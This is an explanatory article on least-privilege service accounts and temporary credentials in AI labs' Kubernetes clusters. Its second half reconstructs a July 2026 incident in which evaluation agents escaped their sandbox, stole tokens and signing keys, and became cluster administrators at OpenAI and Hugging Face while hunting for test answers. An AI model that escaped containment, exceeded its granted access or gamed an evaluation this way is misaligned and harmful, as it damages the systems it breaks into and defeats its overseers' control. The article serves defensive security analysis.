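# Least-privilege access for service accounts in AI labs: replacing standing permissions with temporary credentials

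## Service accounts and permissions in an AI lab's computing clusters

A service account is an identity that software uses to access other systems. AI labs run training, evaluations and internal AI agents under such accounts. Each running job or service is a workload, which presents a credential (a key, a token or a certificate) to prove its identity or permissions. Many service accounts hold broad permissions all the time, even when no job needs them, so anyone who takes over one workload can access everything its account can. Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, on only the resources it needs, for only as long as it needs them. One way to do this is to replace permanent permissions with credentials that are issued for a single task and expire soon afterwards.

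In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used credentials they collected along the way to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI described the episode in a technical report that August. Both companies use Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines.

Google Cloud's *Get started with Kubernetes* defines the basic terms. A node is one machine, physical or virtual, and a cluster is a set of nodes that engineers can treat as a single unit. Programs run inside pods. Each pod has one or more containers, and a container packages a program with the files it needs. Namespaces divide a cluster, for example so that several teams can share it. Requests to read or change anything in the cluster go to a component called the API server. A scheduler assigns pods to nodes, according to Red Hat's *Kubernetes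 overview*, and a program called the kubelet on each node starts the pods there.

The Kubernetes documentation page *Service Accounts* describes a service account as an object in the API server that belongs to one namespace. By default, Kubernetes has no such object for human users and relies on outside login systems to identify them.

### An evaluation job, step by step

A hypothetical lab wants to test a new model on a set of programming problems. An engineer has written a launcher, a program that starts evaluation jobs and runs under a service account named `eval-launcher`. The launcher sends its token to the API server with a request to create a pod in the evaluations namespace.

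The API server checks the request in several stages, described in the Kubernetes guide to API access. Authentication first establishes the requester's identity, and a request that fails gets error 401. Authorization then determines whether that identity may take this action on this object, and a refusal gives error 403. A stolen credential passes authentication, so authorization has to limit the damage. Admission control then inspects the content of whatever the request would create or change, and can alter or reject it. A lab might use it to reject pods that request control of the host machine. Admission control does not apply to reads, so a request to read a stored password faces only authentication and authorization. In this case, `eval-launcher` has permission to create pods, the API server accepts the request, and the scheduler picks a node.

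The kubelet on that node then uses a certificate to authenticate to the API server as the node. It downloads the container image from the lab's private registry, which checks the kubelet's password. The pod's specification names a second service account, `eval-runner`. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet requests a token for that account and puts it in a file inside the pod. It requests a new token once the old one has passed 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old. If the engineer had not named an account, Kubernetes would have assigned the namespace's default account and mounted its token, unless someone had turned off automatic mounting. The default account starts with almost no permissions, though an administrator can add some.

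Once it is running, the job installs a Python library. The invented lab does not let pods contact public package sites, so it keeps copies of packages on an internal server. OpenAI also used this arrangement for its evaluations, and it became a weak point in July 2026. The pod sends the package server a username and key that every evaluation pod shares, and the server checks them against its own list of users. This check does not use the `eval-runner` account, and the server's log records the same username for every job.

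The job then needs the model's checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces). The checkpoint is in cloud storage outside Kubernetes, so the pod needs a credential that the cloud provider will accept. If the lab has set up a trust relationship between the provider and the cluster, the pod can exchange its `eval-runner` token for a temporary cloud credential of its own. Alternatively, the pod can use the cloud metadata service, a local address where software on a cloud machine can collect credentials for the machine's role. The pod then acts as the node. The storage service checks the node's permissions, which have to cover the needs of every pod that might run on that machine and get its credentials this way. Code that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's workers collected node credentials from instance metadata.

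When the job finishes, it sends its scores to a results service that the lab's engineers built. The kubelet has supplied a second token for this, with a two-hour lifetime and an "audience" field that names the results service as the intended recipient. The service checks the token's signature, expiry and audience, then accepts the scores. Kubernetes then deletes the pod, and the API server stops accepting the pod's tokens 60 seconds after the deletion time. The shared package key still works because it isn't tied to the pod.

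Five systems checked credentials for this small job: the API server, the image registry, the package server, the storage service and the results service. An engineer who looked up `eval-runner`'s permissions in Kubernetes would see only part of what the job could access.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

The package key in the example is a static key, a fixed string that works until someone replaces it. Kubernetes used to issue similar credentials. Before version 1.22 it gave each pod a long-lived token, and before version 1.24 it created a permanent token for every service account. Engineers can still create a token that never expires, although the Kubernetes project advises against it.

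A service account token is a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it. The API server checks the token's signature, its audience, whether it is within its period of validity, and whether the objects it refers to are still valid. None of these checks tests whether the sender is the pod for which Kubernetes issued the token. Someone who copies the token out of the pod can therefore use it from elsewhere, provided they can reach the API server over the network and the pod still exists.

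Kubernetes service account tokens are also signed. Each is a JSON Web Token, a short text that lists the account, the pod, the node, the issuer, the audience and the times of issue and expiry, followed by a signature. The issuer signs it with a private signing key, and any system that has the matching public key can verify the signature without keeping a list of tokens, which is convenient in a large cluster. Someone who steals the signing key can make new tokens for any account whose details they know, with any expiry they choose, whereas someone who steals a single token can act as only one account until that token stops working.

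The lifetime of a "short-lived" token depends on the configuration. The sample token in the Kubernetes version 1.35 guide expires exactly 365 days after it is issued. The API server would reject that token once its pod was gone, which for most evaluation jobs would be much sooner, though a training run can keep a pod running for weeks.

A certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. Its holder proves ownership by performing a calculation that requires the matching private key. The private key never crosses the network, so a copy of the certificate from a log file is useless by itself. For programs outside the cluster, Kubernetes recommends a certificate and a well-protected private key as one alternative to a long-lived token. An intruder who controls the machine may still be able to read the private key from disk or use it without copying it.

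Kubernetes clusters usually store passwords and static keys in secrets, objects that each hold a small amount of sensitive data. The Kubernetes documentation page *Secrets* warns that the cluster's database stores secrets unencrypted unless an administrator turns encryption on, and that anyone who is allowed to create a pod in a namespace can use that permission to read every secret there.

### Roles, policies and the cluster administrator

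A policy is a rule that a system checks requests against. In an example from the Kubernetes guide, a policy lets a user named Bob read pods in one namespace. If Bob tries to create a pod there, or to read something in another namespace, the API server rejects the request.

Administrators group permissions into roles to avoid writing a separate rule for each account. A role lists actions and the kinds of object they apply to, such as "get, watch and list" on pods, and a binding gives the role to users, groups or service accounts. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC stands for role-based access control) explains that a binding can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster.

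Kubernetes roles can grant permissions but not deny them, so to take a permission away from `eval-runner`, an engineer has to find every binding that grants it. Some of those bindings may not name `eval-runner`, because every service account belongs to a built-in group, and a role given to that group also applies to accounts created later. Similarly, a role that uses wildcards to allow every action on every resource in a category also covers resources that engineers add to that category later.

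The broadest built-in role is `cluster-admin`, which permits any action on any resource. A cluster administrator is any person or program that holds this role across the whole cluster.

Less powerful roles can also grant more access than their names suggest. The built-in "edit" role does not let its holder view or change roles, but it does let the holder read secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace, and so gain the access of all of them. Similarly, `eval-launcher` in the invented lab is meant only to start jobs, but it can start a pod under `eval-runner`, run any code there, and read the checkpoint.

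### What is different about an AI lab

Plenty of companies run Kubernetes with untidy permissions. AI labs have some features that make the consequences worse and the cleaning-up harder.

Model weights are the most obvious target for a thief. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) ranked unreleased weights above the other assets in its research clusters. Weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with a lab's research ideas, which generally do not exist as a single digital artifact and are spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. To steal weights, a thief may need only one account with permission to read one storage location. Evaluation jobs have to run a model to test it, so their accounts need this permission unless a separate service loads the model and answers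 their queries. In that case, the service's account holds the permission.

Research clusters also start many short jobs. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation at the centre of the July 2026 incident, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI made many attempts at them, giving each run its own container. An administrator cannot approve access by hand at that rate, so engineers choose the easy solution of a single account that every job shares.

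In many evaluations, the model under test writes commands that the system runs without an engineer reading them first. OpenAI's environment offered agents a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Labs run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. They also restrict outbound access, a workload's ability to open connections to the internet or other networks. OpenAI's 2024 article described a policy that blocked all outbound connections except those on an approved list, and an extra layer of isolation for some higher-risk tasks. Credentials are still needed with both measures in place, because a sandboxed job that has to fetch packages must reach the package server and usually has to present a credential to it.

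Finally, researchers change things constantly, and security rules that suit a payroll system would stop them working. According to the 2024 article, rapid changes to infrastructure are part of the work, and exceptions to the rules are vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate. But an exception tends to outlast the experiment it was made for, because removing a permission might break something and keeping it causes no noticeable problem.

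### Outsiders, insiders and the lab's own models

Three kinds of intruder might use a service account. One is an outsider, who first has to get in, for instance through a malicious software package that an evaluation job installs or a key that an engineer left in a public file. The outsider can then use whatever credentials the workload has.

An insider with legitimate access may try to gain more. For example, a researcher whose own login cannot read the weights may still have permission to create pods in a namespace where a service account can read them. The 2024 OpenAI article describes multi-party approval and expiring grants for employees who want access to storage that contains weights. Those controls cover the employee's own account, so they do not help if the employee can start a job under a service account that already has access.

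The lab's own model is the newest of the three, and the 2024 article does not discuss it as a threat. A model that runs commands inside a pod does not need to break in, because its commands may be able to read the token from a file. It also does not need a hostile aim. According to OpenAI, its agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks when they went looking for the answers.

A thief, an employee or a model can use a service account equally well, because the systems that check its credentials check nothing else. When an employee logs in, a company can also look for warning signs, such as an unfamiliar device or an odd hour, and ask for a second proof of identity. A program cannot answer a prompt on a phone, and an evaluation account that starts hundreds of jobs at three in the morning may be doing what its owners intended. If that account reads a checkpoint it has never read before,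 the storage log will show the name `eval-runner`, or perhaps only the name of the node, and investigators will need other records to work out who or what used the account.

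## Least privilege and standing permissions

The usual rule for how much access an account like `eval-runner` should have is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule dates from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles for designing controls on who can read and change stored information. Levchenko's computer security course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page.

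Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also expected fewer unintended interactions between powerful programs, and less work for anyone investigating the misuse of a privilege. In a lab, for example, investigators of a copied checkpoint would have three accounts to look into if only three could read it, but may have hundreds if every evaluation account could.

### Resources, actions and time

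A permission allows certain actions on certain resources for a certain time. An administrator can get any one of these three wrong even when the other two are right.

Suppose an evaluation job reads one checkpoint during its first ten minutes. The lab stores 500 checkpoints, and the storage service supports four actions on each: list, read, write and delete. An account with all of these permissions for all 1,440 minutes of the day has 500 × 4 × 1,440 = 2,880,000 combinations of checkpoint, action and minute. Limiting the account to the right checkpoint leaves 5,760 combinations, then limiting it to reading leaves 1,440, and ending the permission after ten minutes leaves 10. The count is crude, since a minute of deleting can do more harm than a minute of listing, but each limit removes access that the other two allow.

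A common GitHub credential can give an AI agent access to too many repositories and too many actions. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that uses a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The agent could still read all of those repositories if an engineer turned off the 16 write tools, and could still write to one if the engineer limited it to that repository instead.

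Developers seem more careless about resources than about actions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. About 23% of the applications used a wildcard for actions, for instance to allow every operation in Amazon's file storage. About 80% used a wildcard for resources, and 45% had at least one permission that covered every resource in the owner's Amazon account.

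Saltzer and Schroeder's wording of least privilege covers how long access lasts as well as how much is granted, because a finished job needs no privileges. But Badman and Kosinski (2026) note in the IBM explainer *What is just-in-time access?* that most people think of least privilege as a matter of scope, meaning how much a user can access.

### What makes a permission standing

Let P(t) be the set of actions and resources that policy allows an account at time t, and let N(t) be the set that its current tasks need. Least privilege holds when P(t) equals N(t) at all times. A standing permission stays in P(t) from the day an administrator grants it until someone removes it, whether or not it is in N(t).

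Some permissions never appear in N(t) because none of the account's tasks uses them. A lab can delete these permanently once it has identified them. Other permissions, such as permission to read a checkpoint, appear in N(t) for only part of the day. Deleting one of these would break the job that uses it, so the lab has to grant it when the job needs it and remove it afterwards. This is called just-in-time access.

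Short-lived credentials do not remove standing permissions by themselves. If `eval-runner` gets a new token every hour but has a role that lets it read checkpoints at any time, each new token gives it access to the same storage. Someone who copies a token out of the pod loses access within the hour, but someone who controls the pod can keep using each new token.

The table shows what an intruder gets under each combination, assuming the intruder cannot obtain a new grant just by asking for one.

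| Credential | Permission | Intruder with a copy of the credential | Intruder in control of the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Standing | Access until an engineer replaces the key | Access at any time |
| One-hour token | Standing | Access for up to an hour | Access at any time, with each new token |
| Static key | Half an hour per task | Access during each grant, until an engineer replaces the key | Access during each grant |
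| One-hour token | Half an hour per task | Access until the token or the grant ends | Access during each grant |

Vaults, which are protected stores for passwords and keys, have the same limitation as short-lived tokens. NHI Management Group's *Zero standing privileges and the new baseline for NHI access* makes the point that a secret in a vault can still open broad access if nobody removed the permission behind it. (NHI stands for non-human identity.)

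A permission can also outlast its grant by accident. If a token contains a list of permissions and the storage service accepts that list without checking whether the grant is still active, a one-hour token issued at the start of a half-hour grant keeps working for 30 minutes after the grant ends. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access. They warned that a system that stores the result of an earlier check must update it when someone's authority changes.

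### Access that an account holds, can request or can reach

An account holds a permission if policy allows it to perform the action now. It can request a permission if a person or program must first approve or deny the request. It can reach a resource indirectly if it can take over another account that has access.

In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "domain" as the set of objects that a user or program may currently access directly. This corresponds to the permissions an account holds. It excludes anything the account could request, because the access must be current, and anything it could reach through another account, because the access must be direct.

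In the invented lab, `eval-launcher` does not have permission to read checkpoints, but it can reach them by starting a pod under `eval-runner`. Replacing `eval-runner`'s standing permission with the ability to request half an hour of access would not prevent this, because `eval-launcher` could still start the pod and have it make the request. To work out an account's full reach, an engineer would list every account it can take over, then every account those can take over, and so on until the list stops growing. The reach is everything the listed accounts hold or can request.

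A list of held permissions can therefore make an account look safer than it is. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions that could help an intruder gain more, for instance by taking on another role. The difference between holding access and being able to request it also matters in the dispute over Anthropic's definition of insider access.

### The case for removing standing permissions

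Most permissions are unused most of the time, but an intruder who steals an account's credentials can still use them. A lab should therefore remove permissions between uses.

Ample evidence shows that intruders steal credentials. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) introduces the company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Credential abuse, previously the most common way in, was the entry point for 13% of them, compared with 31% for the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The 13% counts only the first step of an attack. An intruder who enters through a software flaw may steal credentials afterwards, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that contributes data to Verizon, puts credential abuse at any stage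 of the attack at 39% of breaches. This figure is more relevant here, although it does not separate service accounts from people's logins.

The claim about idle permissions has weaker support. Yeboah-Duako and Datta built a program that finds the calls to Amazon's services in an application's source code and compares the permissions those calls require with the ones the developers granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed. The averages are far higher because a single wildcard can stand for hundreds of permissions, but the paper gives two different sets of averages, so the median is safer to cite. The sample covers only applications that were built with one popular toolkit and whose developers had written the permissions into the project files, so the excess could be smaller or larger in an AI lab's accounts.

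The study identifies permissions that the code never uses, which should be deleted, but it does not measure how much of the day a necessary permission sits idle. The argument for temporary credentials depends on that idle time, which has to be inferred from how jobs work. A job that loads a checkpoint in ten minutes and then runs tests for six hours needs its read permission for only about 3% of its running time. This seems likely to be common among evaluation jobs and rare among data loaders, which read all the time. A lab could measure idle time on its own cluster by comparing its access logs with its roles.

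One application in the study manages a list of tasks. Its five functions share six permissions on a database table, but each function needs only one. An intruder who exploits a bug in the function that displays tasks can use its idle permissions to delete or alter every record.

Incident data suggests the same but does not prove it. The Center for Internet Security reports that attackers exploited no vulnerability in 83% of the incidents in which they gained higher privileges. It blames misconfigurations, excessive permissions and credential abuse, but does not say how much each contributed. The full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), instead examines a public catalogue of techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges. It finds that managing privileges helps against about 65% of them and installing patches against about 10%. These percentages count every technique equally,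 however often attackers use it.

AI agents add a risk that does not depend on an intruder. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. In more than 30% of cases, six of the agents chose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would have been enough. To finish its task, an agent may use a permission that an engineer regards as idle.

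A standing permission has some value even when it is idle, because it lets a job start immediately and still works when the system that grants temporary access has failed. A lab that removes standing permissions has to replace this reliability, which is one reason to keep a route for emergency access.

One reason to prefer automatic removal to periodic manual cleanup is that permission errors can go unfixed for months. In Verizon's data on companies' outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and permission errors remained unresolved for almost eight months. One cause may be that, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people quickly notice when a system refuses access by mistake but may not notice when it allows access by mistake. If a temporary grant is too short, the job fails and its owner complains the same day.

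### Account-hours in a lab with 2,000 accounts

A hypothetical lab with 2,000 service accounts, each with standing access to something sensitive, has 2,000 × 24 = 48,000 account-hours of standing access a day.

Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 accounts need access for half an hour a day and the other 200 run continuously. If temporary access exactly matches these needs, the first group uses 900 account-hours a day and the second uses 4,800. The total is 5,700, down 88% from 48,000 with standing permissions. On average, about 238 accounts have access at any moment, instead of all 2,000.

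The 200 continuous accounts now make up 84% of the remaining account-hours, so more work on the other 1,800 would achieve very little. Cutting those accounts' access from 30 minutes to 15 would reduce the total by 450 account-hours, while redesigning 50 of the continuous jobs to need only half an hour a day would reduce it by 1,175. Even if engineers removed all access from the 1,800 accounts, the total would still be 4,800, or 10% of the original.

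The result depends on grants that last little longer than the jobs they cover. If each of the 1,800 accounts runs ten short jobs a day and gets a half-hour grant for each, the total rises to 13,800 account-hours and the reduction shrinks to 71%. The count also doesn't reflect how sensitive the access is. An hour of read access to unreleased weights matters more than an hour of read access to a test log, and a lab whose continuous accounts serve its best models still has the hours it would most want to eliminate. Nor does the count account for breadth, so half an hour of access to every checkpoint counts the same as half an hour of access to one.

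### Continuous jobs, patient intruders and automatic approval

One valid objection is that continuous jobs gain little from temporary permissions. If a job uses a permission all day, N(t) always contains it, so there is no idle time to remove. Short-lived credentials still help against someone who copies a token and leaves, and the lab can still narrow the resources and actions the permission covers.

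But some continuous jobs do not use all their permissions continuously. A training run might read data without a break but spend only five minutes every two hours saving a checkpoint, so it needs permission to write to checkpoint storage for a total of one hour a day. Granting write access only during saves would help most with the 200 accounts that dominate the example. However, each such run would need 12 grants a day, and a failed grant could lose two hours of training.

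A patient intruder is harder to guard against. The account in the example works for half an hour at the same time each day, so an intruder who has taken over its workload and can stay there waits at most 23 and a half hours for access. A program can check for a new credential every second with very little computing power. Verizon found that attackers had copied credentials from the operating system, most notably from the memory of running Windows machines, in 20% of the incidents it could examine in detail. AI training clusters do not usually run Windows, but collecting whatever credentials a machine is using is clearly an established practice among attackers.

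Temporary access helps most against intruders who cannot stay in the system. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes credentials for automated software builds that belong to one job and last for minutes, so a leaked one is of little use. Evaluation jobs are similar in that a pod's containers stop when its job ends. This removes an intruder from the pod before the next job starts, unless the intruder has also taken over the node, the launcher or something else that survives. If an intruder has to wait for access to be granted, the lab also has more time to notice them. An intruder who is inside the workload while it is using its access can still do whatever the grant allows.

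The strongest objection to temporary credentials is that automatic approval can turn them, in effect, into standing permissions with an extra step before each use. Labs run too many jobs for people to approve each request, so a program has to do it. If the program grants every request from a recognised workload, an intruder who has compromised that workload can get credentials by requesting them.

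Identity checks do not solve this, because an intruder who controls `eval-runner`'s pod also has `eval-runner`'s identity. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents do to cloud systems, points out that workload identity shows which workload is running but not what it is about to do or whether that is safe.

A better test is whether the account could get the permission when none of its tasks needs it. To refuse that request, the system has to check something the workload does not control. It could use the scheduler's record to confirm that the job has just started, allow one checkpoint read per job, and refuse any checkpoint that the engineer did not name when submitting the job. For especially sensitive resources, it could still ask a person to approve the request. Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule of this kind a "prescript". Someone must follow it before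 getting access, which gives a human the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Standing Privileges* likewise combines the time limit with controls on entitlements and approval.

Such checks are easier for a fixed job than for an agent, because an engineer can list in advance what an evaluation job will read, while an agent chooses its tools as it works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding separately whether to allow each proposed action, based on its type, arguments, timing and the chain of delegation behind it. The paper also notes that there is no widely adopted way to express the purpose a human approved in a form that the systems holding the resources can enforce. Without one, a program can confirm that an agent is allowed to read a file, but not that the task calls for it.

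Even an automatic grant that nobody questions leaves a record of the request and gives the lab a single place to cut off an account. But to count its account-hours accurately, a lab should treat any permission available on demand as one the account always holds. If half of the 1,800 occasional accounts in the example get access whenever they ask, they contribute 21,600 account-hours a day. The total is then 26,850, and the 88% fall becomes 44%.

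## What shared and standing credentials opened in the July 2026 breaches

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into OpenAI's systems and then Hugging Face's. They used a shared login, leaked user tokens, two stolen signing keys and service accounts with more permissions than they needed. They also exploited software flaws, several of them previously unknown, that no change to permissions would have removed. Using the incident as evidence for temporary credentials therefore requires separating the credential problems from the software flaws.

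The fullest accounts are OpenAI's August report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which appeared on 27 July. Each company was describing its own failures, and OpenAI's account changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access, but its August report said that they got out through the package server. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction published on 25 September, draws on evidence the agents left in public. It reports many actions that nobody had described before, so the known chain of steps may still have gaps.

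### One package-server login for many jobs

OpenAI's package server ran JFrog's Artifactory software, and many research jobs shared one credential for it. The credential, labeled "reader" in OpenAI's chronology, was meant to let agents download software, but they could also use it to leave files on the server.

On 12 May, an agent that was missing a database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they had it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI says they exploited no vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential was enough. OpenAI had put each run in its own container, but the credential let all of them write to the same server.

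By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them make the server fetch pages from the internet. The jobs had no direct outbound access, but the server did, so they could reach the internet through it.

On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, agents in an ExploitGym run turned the ordinary access they had through the shared login into an administrator token by exploiting a flaw in an old Artifactory feature for renewing tokens. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own, so letting the shared login or the token expire would no longer have removed them. By 29 June they were running commands on the Artifactory server under its own service account.

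Some of this might have been prevented if the server had not issued a renewal token to the shared account. The agents started from that token, and a job that only downloads packages has no obvious need for one. Separate credentials for each job would have let responders identify which job had exploited the flaw and cut that job off, but would not have fixed the flaw.

Responders had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. They traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents kept their access until their own traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

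### Access without the shared login

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable features and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached a public bug-tracking site after finding a different flaw in the same server.

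The agents also rebuilt their message board, this time by writing messages into folder names. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) summarises OpenAI's Black Hat security conference talk about the incident. He says the feature that agents used for the new board required no login. OpenAI had removed the credential, but the server still granted some permissions to anyone who could connect to it.

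On 9 July the server issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Anonymous access is off by default in Artifactory and unsuitable for production systems, according to its release notes, cited in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's report does not explain why its server allowed anonymous access.

The one-year anonymous token seems to have done less damage than several other credentials in the incident. The damage was limited because these tokens allowed so little, and OpenAI records that agents later tried to get administrator rights and failed. A shorter lifetime would have made little difference, because a server that gives tokens to anonymous users will give them another when the first expires.

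Also on 9 July, an agent gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the agent when it tried to connect to the internet from there. It then went through the package server, which still had outbound access.

### From leaked user tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their evaluation tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the tokens on the message board for other agents to use. The agents also used leaked credentials elsewhere. According to OpenAI's July statement, they accessed four accounts on four outside services, using one as a relay and another for storage.

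Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a worker return its own settings, which included production credentials. At 16:07 that day, agents used a second flaw to run commands on a worker for the first time. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents then moved between systems by relying on identity rather than exploits. They collected a node's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, presented themselves to Kubernetes as that node, and requested new service account tokens.

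trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, another reading of Hugging Face's timeline, says that these tokens belonged to storage drivers, which are programs that connect pods to storage. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. The drivers' role also allowed them to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and the agents immediately used this to start a pod with access to its host machine's files. From there they gained root on the node and spread to eleven nodes.

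The agents became administrators in less than 13 hours, so a 24-hour token lifetime is long enough to cover the whole process. But a ten-minute token would probably have worked just as well for them, because they used the permission at once and could have requested another token. Removing the drivers' permission to create pods across the cluster would have helped more, assuming the storage system could work without it.

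Next, the agents read the cluster's secrets. A chronology by Everywan places this between 20:23 and 21:32 and says one secret object contained 136 keys. Kubernetes grants read access to a secret object as a whole, so an account that needed only one of the keys could read all 136. According to trackr.live, the keys included one to Hugging Face's private network and the credential for an internal connector, a service that gave access to the company's Kubernetes clusters.

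The connector's credential gave the widest access of any in the incident. OpenAI says an agent used a compromised worker's service account token to read the connector secret, then used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Hugging Face had shared the credential across clusters. It had also tied the credential to a built-in group with full administrator rights, through what noze calls a provisioning error. trackr.live cites Hugging Face's statement that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second.

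The connector advertised 54 destinations, but the agents did not take over all of them. OpenAI's summary confirms administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a pod with access to its host's files in another. noze puts the connector step at 22:43, while OpenAI puts it between shortly before midnight and around midnight. Either way, the agents went from a first command on one worker to a list of the company's clusters in between six and a half and eight hours. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours is the time until they had administrator and host-level access across several clusters.

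The other stolen keys opened systems outside Kubernetes:

- With the private-network key, the agents enrolled 181 devices under their control in Hugging Face's corporate network, as Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, reports.
- With a signing key, they made their own tokens for an internal storage service and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.
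- With a key for the company's source code, they changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to change the code. It was closed without any change reaching production.
- With access to Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging system, they searched for information about their evaluation, according to Swarm traces.

The damage to customers was small compared with this access. Thubron reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed no customer content except a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. This is probably due more to what the agents were looking for than to any limit on their permissions. An attacker with the same credentials could have accessed other files.

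### The node credentials that Hugging Face's cluster refused

One agent gained much less from stolen credentials. It was running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to customers, whereas an internal research model carried out most of the breach. The GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a different Hugging Face worker and collected that node's temporary credentials. Kubernetes authenticated the agent as the node and let it read information about the node and its pod, but denied its requests for secrets and wider listings.

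The cluster refused the agent's requests because the node had no permission for them. This is good evidence for narrow permissions, since an intruder held a genuine credential. It did not matter that the credential was temporary, because the agent made its requests while it still worked.

The other agents got further with the same kind of credential, though. They used the node's identity to get service account tokens rather than to request secrets directly, and one of those accounts could create pods across the cluster. Because the kubelet has to request tokens for its node's pods, a node with few permissions of its own can still do anything that the service accounts on it can do. OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-5.6 agent tried this route, so the refusal does not prove that its node was safe.

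### The signing key left in OpenAI's package server

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others went back to work on OpenAI's package server. On 13 July they used a malicious software package to run code on the server and stole the key it used to sign tokens. They made themselves an administrator token with the key, and half an hour later they were using that token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

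They also left copies behind in parts of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The stored key was encrypted, but the material needed to decrypt it was there too, along with code for making tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation run found these files. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

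The key had therefore kept working for six days after its theft. OpenAI points out that agents that could make new administrator tokens at any time did not need to keep a hidden program on the server. Replacing the key during those six days would have made the stolen copy useless, but OpenAI did not yet know about the theft, so the replacement would have had to be scheduled. It would have locked out only agents that had nothing but the old copy, because those that could still run code inside the server could have read the new key.

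The agents went well beyond the package server that day. In OpenAI's Black Hat account, which Willison quotes, they collected cloud credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts that had too many permissions, and eventually became cluster administrators. They also gained tokens for OpenAI's secrets manager (a cloud-hosted vault) and for the systems that manage cloud identities and build software.

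According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents read 956 secrets from the secrets manager at 14:43, including the package server's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They did not gain root on the node running the package server until 15:59, through a known Linux flaw, and they created a privileged pod at 16:35. If these times are right, a cloud credential from an already compromised worker was enough to read the 956 secrets. A package server or an evaluation job probably doesn't need access to that many.

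A monitoring tool had flagged unusual identity-related activity at 12:03, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the first hours of 20 July they terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the models, and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards. OpenAI later removed the package server from this research environment.

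OpenAI says the intrusion into its own infrastructure on 19 July did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach but did lead to the discovery of who was responsible. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them as part of the response it described on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The two companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

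### Narrower scope or shorter lifetime

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run code, and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and better monitoring of machine identities. Delinea, which sells access-management tools, takes a similar view in *Every credential was a read*.

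This describes the later stages at Hugging Face well. It is less accurate for OpenAI, where the package server issued an administrator token that it should have refused and agents used a Linux flaw to take over a node. SANS also recommends least privilege and short credential lifetimes together, although the two would have had very different effects here.

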